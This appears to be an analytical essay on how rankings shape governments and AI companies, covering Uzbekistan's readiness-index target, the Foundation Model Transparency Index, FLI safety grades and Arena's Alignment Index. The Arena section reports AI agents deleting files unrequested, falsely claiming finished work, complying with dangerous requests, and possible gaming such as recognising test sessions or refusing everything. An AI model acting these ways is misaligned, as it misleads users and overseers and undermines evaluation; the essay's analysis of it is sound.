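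Other evidence suggests that the rank received too much credit. Uzbekistan's national contact point cited the 17-place rise in 2024 as a sign of "significant progress in AI development and readiness" in an entry it submitted to the OECD, *The Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (2025). The same entry records that nobody had evaluated the strategy. The rank rose partly because the strategy existed, so the rise is poor evidence that the strategy works. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Uzbekistan* (2025), a review by a Tashkent university's Center for Policy Research and Outreach, points to skills shortages and gaps in infrastructure.

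The pattern varies in other countries. Türkiye scored 77 for policy capacity in 2025, although Iida and colleagues say it had not fulfilled commitments in its national strategy from several years before. They also found that many countries still lacked dedicated funding for AI, even as strategies became common. India scored 96 for policy and backed its plans with almost $1.3 billion over five years. It had acquired 38,000 specialised AI chips, against an initial target of 10,000. Switzerland came 26th with only 39 for policy, so a rich country with strong research and infrastructure can do well without pursuing a high policy score.

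Levy Yeyati's claim therefore seems right about some documents, but nobody has shown that it is right about large budgets. If rankings distort only documents, the distortion would cost most governments fairly little. Writing a strategy takes officials' time and perhaps a consultant's fee, and a government may need one anyway. The damage would be greater if ministers treated a better rank as proof that they had solved the problem and stopped asking whether hospitals, schools and businesses were using AI well.

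Settling the question would require budget records for many countries. Researchers could use them to check whether, after Oxford Insights changed its method in 2025, governments with rank targets moved more money than others towards the areas that the new method weights more heavily.

### What a rank target can do for a government

A rank target can help a president control ministries that would rather judge their own performance. A ministry can meet a target of 57 AI projects by relabelling projects it was already planning as "AI". It has less influence over a rank that a foreign organisation calculates partly from other bodies' data. Journalists can also check the rank each year in a minute or two, which they can seldom do with the results of government technology programmes.

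Uzbekistan's resolution named the ministries responsible for the rank, gave them intermediate targets and put the prime minister in charge of checking progress. It also gave ministries until May 2025 to hand over the data it listed. AI policy involves many departments, and each has reasons to keep its data to itself. A president who wants them to cooperate may find a single public target easier to enforce than a long technical plan.

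A low score can also draw attention to a real weakness. Under the action plan, experts were to analyse Uzbekistan's position and make proposals, and the government later proposed to expand computing, one of the country's weak areas. The index is not given as a reason for this in the published accounts. But if it did prompt the proposal, it was useful, much as Doing Business seems to have helped some governments choose reforms.

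An index rank is a less convincing check on a government's ministers if the index's producer also advises that government. A president could reduce this problem by also using an index from an organisation that does not advise the country. Uzbekistan would have looked much worse on the IMF's index in 2024.

Setting targets for the parts of an index, and not only for the total, would also help. Uzbekistan could aim for an infrastructure score of 60, for example, so that a new ethics document could not make up for slow progress on computing. Unlike a rank, such a target does not depend on what other countries do. But officials could still game it if they knew exactly which figures went into it.

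### Rivalry between neighbours

A target rank puts governments in competition with each other. Uzbekistan, for example, cannot enter the top 50 unless another country drops out. Viet Nam came fifth in South-East Asia in the 2025 index, behind Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines. To reach the top three, it would have to pass at least two of them.

Officials and newspapers in Central Asia compare neighbours. Kazakhstan's ministry announced that its country led the region, and Kun.uz ran a headline about Uzbekistan's last place in the IMF index. In early 2025 Kazakhstan's government promised to train a million people in AI skills, and later that year Uzbekistan's president promised to train five million by 2030. Uzbekistan may have been trying to outdo Kazakhstan, but it has nearly twice as many people, and there is no record of its president citing Kazakhstan's promise as a reason.

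Signs of hurry are just as ambiguous. Uzbekistan's president approved the strategy less than seven weeks after the decree that ordered it, but the government had announced plans to write one by 2023. The resolution called for a national "Big Data" database by September 2025, while officials had until December to send the cabinet new draft rules on protecting personal data in AI. Writing the rules first would have been safer, especially because the listed data included medical scans. But existing privacy law still applied, and nothing links the order of these deadlines to the index.

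Stirling has encouraged a milder kind of competition. In an interview for The Astana Times' *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government?*, he advised Kazakhstan to "shout about the successes" of people who had set up companies there, to attract others. Competing for founders can benefit a country even if its index rank never rises. It also gives governments another reason to publicise a good rank, whether or not they changed any policy to get it.

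### The United States and China

The United States and China compete hardest in AI, and it seems they would do so even without an index. Neither government made a place in a readiness index its central goal. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. China's national AI plan of 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and sets targets for the size of its AI industry.

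Iida and colleagues write that American AI governance now centres on "maintaining the country's global ranking", but the passage they quote to support this is about keeping a competitive edge and doesn't mention any index. They also describe a July 2025 executive order that promotes exports of American AI technology to secure the country's dominance. A government can want to lead the world in AI without trying to improve a British consultancy's rating of its public services.

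China's behaviour fits this reading. Its government has put more than $140 billion into computer chips through a national investment fund, but its secrecy about AI in public services probably lowers its rank. Publishing more would be a very cheap way to raise its rank, so Chinese leaders either care little about the index or care more about secrecy.

Leaderboards of AI models are closer to what the two governments are competing over. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages are misleading because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink both percentages without changing how often either model wins. The share of votes each model wins is a better measure. The American lead fell from roughly 110 points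 to about 23, which means the best American model went from winning about 65% of head-to-head votes against its Chinese rival to about 53%.

A figure like that could make politicians more anxious than a readiness index would, since it suggests that a rival has almost caught up. In January 2025 Donald Trump called the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but politicians would have noticed DeepSeek without a leaderboard. It had released a strong model that anyone could download, said it had spent very little on training, and set off a steep fall in American technology shares.

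## Ranking AI companies on safety and transparency

If companies will work to climb a coding leaderboard, they might also work to climb a safety ranking. Three rankings offer a way to find out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they tell the public, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices, and Arena's Alignment Index ranks models on how they behave while doing real work. Companies have published new information because of the transparency index, though some later stopped doing so. There is much less evidence that a poor safety grade has changed a company's policies.

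### One hundred points for disclosure

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies on how transparent they are about their foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. A company that publishes how much electricity it used in training earns the point for that indicator, however large the amount.

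Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then reply before publication. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI shared last place with 14.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 may not mean that companies became less open, because only nine indicators stayed the same that year. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged the others, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

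The companies changed as well. Fourteen wrote reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to write one. The average score of eight companies that appeared in both editions fell from 52.9 to 47.1, which is about a third of the fall in the overall average. A ninth company, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. The rest of the overall fall came from changes in which companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of 21.5, and the companies that left had scored well.

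Six companies have appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 36 | 43 | +7 |

These six companies were more open on average in 2025 than in 2023, even though points had become harder to earn. The two lowest scorers in 2023 rose the most, and the two highest fell the most. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, with 31 to 46 points. Investors in the Doing Business experiment also reacted mainly to bad ranks. But these five companies have similar trade secrets and legal worries, which could produce similar scores even if they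 ignored rank.

### New disclosures, and some that disappeared

The best evidence that the index changed what companies did comes from 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. They published it in reports written for the index, so the index probably prompted most of it. New information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer roughly half of their points. Several companies first disclosed how much computing power they used to train their main models. Other disclosures were less demanding, such as a statement that a company had not used human labour to create training data.

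In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to an average of 18.9 answers after seeing their provisional scores, and their final scores were almost ten points higher. Some of this information was already public. But Wan and colleagues credit the index with some new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft, which eight of the 13 companies now explain. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

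Companies also earn points for filling in the form well. Those that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for those that did not. The averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5, on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, such as whether the model's weights were available. Six indicators are too few to be sure, but a large part of the gap seems to have come from the work of reporting. IBM copied the format of the researchers' examples in almost every answer. Copying the format is not gaming if the answers are true, because the public still gets the information.

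Companies can earn some points without telling the public much. For example, a company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. The researchers sensibly wanted to avoid penalising companies for information they could not obtain, but the rule means a company can raise its score while its electricity use remains undisclosed.

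Companies also stopped disclosing some information they had previously shared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting its training compute and carbon emissions. Meta's report on Llama 2 described the kinds of harmful requests the model should refuse, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. A company decides what to disclose with each new model, so it can disclose less than it did the year before.

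Competition discourages companies from disclosing the information this kind of ranking rewards. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help rivals work out its methods. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold information about their data. IBM and Writer, by contrast, disclosed that their models cost about $10 million and $7–8 million to build, respectively. The companies thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it. The three top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which ask more questions about a model than ordinary users do. Their customers may therefore have encouraged openness as much as the index did.

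None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Twelve published results on capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at launch. Developers have a commercial reason to report a high coding score, but a report on risks can help someone sue them.

The index may have a larger effect through legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency rules in the EU AI Act, which now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If scores for data rise in later editions, companies may be obeying the law rather than competing for rank.

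### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes safety grades for AI companies twice a year. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise put profit before safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used policy documents, research, news reports, and a voluntary survey of the companies.

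| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 (out of 4.3) | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

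Letter grades, like ranks, can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so newspapers could report that it had failed. The larger gaps are more informative. Anthropic's score, for example, was twice Meta's. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that humans might be unable to control.

Unlike most indicators in the transparency index, these grades depend heavily on judgement. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for working with the military. A reader who approves of defence contracts, or thinks loss of control unlikely, could reasonably weigh the same evidence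 differently. The separate grades for each area make that easier to do than a single overall grade would.

### What companies did after a poor grade

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It argued that its business customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. The results partly fit this complaint, because companies known for open models took four of the five lowest places. But releasing models openly didn't prevent Mistral from answering the survey, and answering might have earned it a better grade for information sharing.

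Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' participation "shows that they care". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered for the first time in the previous edition. Five answered again in 2026. Their participation benefits the public, but a company can fill in a survey without changing how it builds AI, and Tegmark's reported remarks include no example of a policy that changed.

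Meta is the most promising case of a company improving after a bad grade, whereas xAI got worse after its D. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a magazine report that Meta failed in the 2024 edition, when Anthropic came first with a C. Meta then received a D and a D+. The 2026 reviewers noted that it had added provisions on loss of control. But Meta also replaced the leaders of its AI work in 2025, and European and Californian law gave large developers separate reasons to write safety policies. A memo or an employee's account linking a grade to a new policy would be stronger evidence that the grades had an effect.

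The leading companies' behavior is stronger evidence against the index's influence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts", but Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. A ranking puts little pressure on a company to keep an expensive promise if its closest rivals are dropping theirs too. Letter grades can work better than ranks in this situation, because reviewers can lower every company's grade at once.

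Bad grades probably matter most for companies near the bottom of the ranking. The headline of Kulp’s (2025) report on the previous edition, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst performers. But a headline can embarrass a company only if its customers, staff or investors care about the subject. DeepSeek and xAI, the two companies that stayed out of the survey after appearing in it, both received lower grades the next time.

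### Arena's Alignment Index

Policies and surveys are indirect evidence of how an AI model behaves. Arena, the company behind the chatbot votes, launched its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, to measure behaviour directly. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work, such as writing code or preparing documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Grok 4.7 could score well despite xAI's F in the institute's index because that index grades a company's practices rather than its models' conduct.

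IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) lists three kinds of failure that the index covers. An agent may take an action the user did not request, such as deleting their files; attribute a statement or fact to the wrong source; or falsely say that it has finished a task, such as a check it never ran.

Arena had already described false reports, which it called "bluffing", in the method for its general ranking of agents. An agent bluffs when it presents a result as complete although it could have told the user that part of the work was missing. Arena assigns models to agent sessions at random so that no model looks worse merely because it received harder tasks.

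Arena reports that newer generations of models score better. They may be more honest, or they may just have fewer failures to hide. Suppose an older model fails 40 of 100 tasks and hides a quarter of those failures, making 10 false reports. A newer model fails 10 tasks and hides half of them, making 5. The newer model makes half as many false reports per task, even though it is twice as likely to lie when it fails. Dividing false reports by failed tasks would measure honesty separately from competence.

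Developers could also raise a score without improving the model:

- They could train it to end every answer with a warning that some of the work may be incomplete. It would make fewer false claims, but users could no longer tell which results needed checking.
- They could make it ask permission for every small step. It would take fewer unauthorised actions and waste its users' time.
- They could train it to recognise Arena's sessions and behave more carefully there than elsewhere.

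A good score would have to reward warnings on unfinished work and penalise them on finished work. Arena's other rankings may discourage some ways of gaming the score, because an agent that constantly interrupts people will probably get more complaints. If developers can see alignment scores from their private tests on Arena, they could also inflate their public scores by choosing which results to disclose. There is no public evidence that any developer has done these things, and the index is only two months old.

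Capability still offers a separate prize. Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) in November by 107 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol came 13th.

On December 3, Arena added a ranking of AI agents by how often they carry out dangerous requests. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena selected 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, on an isolated computer with no internet access, and had other models judge the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs. The best, Inkling 2 Small, complied in 3.6%, and the worst, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in 44.2%.

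For the average model, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. If every request had the same 15% chance of success on each attempt, the figure would have been about 56%. The models must therefore have consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others, and developers can use this pattern to look for weaknesses.

Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, while those that began with a written reply complied in only 2.1%. A developer might therefore train its agent always to write first, but this would not make the agent safer if writing is only what agents do when they are about to refuse. That would be an example of the causal version of Goodhart's law. A model could also score perfectly by refusing everything, so the ranking needs a matching test of harmless requests.

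### A precedent in foreign aid

Publish What You Fund, a small British campaign group, produces the Aid Transparency Index, which ranks government agencies and other foreign aid donors by how much they publish about their spending. As with the transparency index for AI, the group has no legal power and asks powerful organisations for information they may prefer to keep private.

Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver studied the influence of Publish What You Fund's Aid Transparency Index using statistics and interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries. In *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, Weaver concludes that the index did influence donors. It clearly defined what openness required, and donors accepted its authority because Publish What You Fund was independent and checked the results with them and with outside reviewers. Weaver's article appeared on Publish What You Fund's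 own website, but the research was also published in an academic journal.

Agencies responded very differently, however. *A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) traces the index's influence mainly to people inside the agencies, through professional norms, learning and peer pressure. An index of this kind works best where some officials already want to publish more and can use a poor rank to persuade their colleagues.

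AI companies have such people too. In 2024 some companies set up internal procedures for answering the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and its researchers spent months discussing disclosures with employees. But disclosure can reveal an AI company's methods to competitors, whereas an aid agency that publishes its projects may face awkward questions but doesn't run that risk. Aid agencies also spend public money, which gives citizens a claim to know where it went. It should therefore be easier to get AI companies to disclose safety policies and records of misuse than details of training.

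### Published policies and actual practice

The two company rankings mostly measure what companies publish, so a developer that publishes a detailed safety framework and ignores it could outrank one that tests its models thoroughly but says little. Uzbekistan's climb in the AI readiness index shows how much a document alone can raise a score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely a model performs.

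The reply is that outsiders can check published commitments, and have fewer grounds to criticise a company that makes none. The institute's reviewers could criticise four companies for weakening their promises to pause only because those promises were public. Because companies had signed a list of commitments, researchers could also count how many had reported on model security.

But a promise is easier to check when it is specific. "We will test for dangerous capabilities before release" is hard to check if nobody outside the company knows when the tests took place or what result would stop the launch. A promise to let a named outside group test a model for four weeks, and to publish that group's findings, is much easier to check. Rankings could give most of their credit for specific promises like this and for evidence that the company kept them. They would also have to mark down broken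 promises without making it safer to promise nothing, for example by scoring a company that makes no promises no higher than one that breaks them.

Behavioural tests can reveal some things that company documents don't. If a company says that its agents ask before deleting files, Arena's sessions can show whether they do. But somebody has to inspect the company itself to learn whether it rushed a safety review, ignored a worried employee or protected an unreleased model from theft. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a ranking that used the auditors' findings would depend much less on how well each company describes itself.
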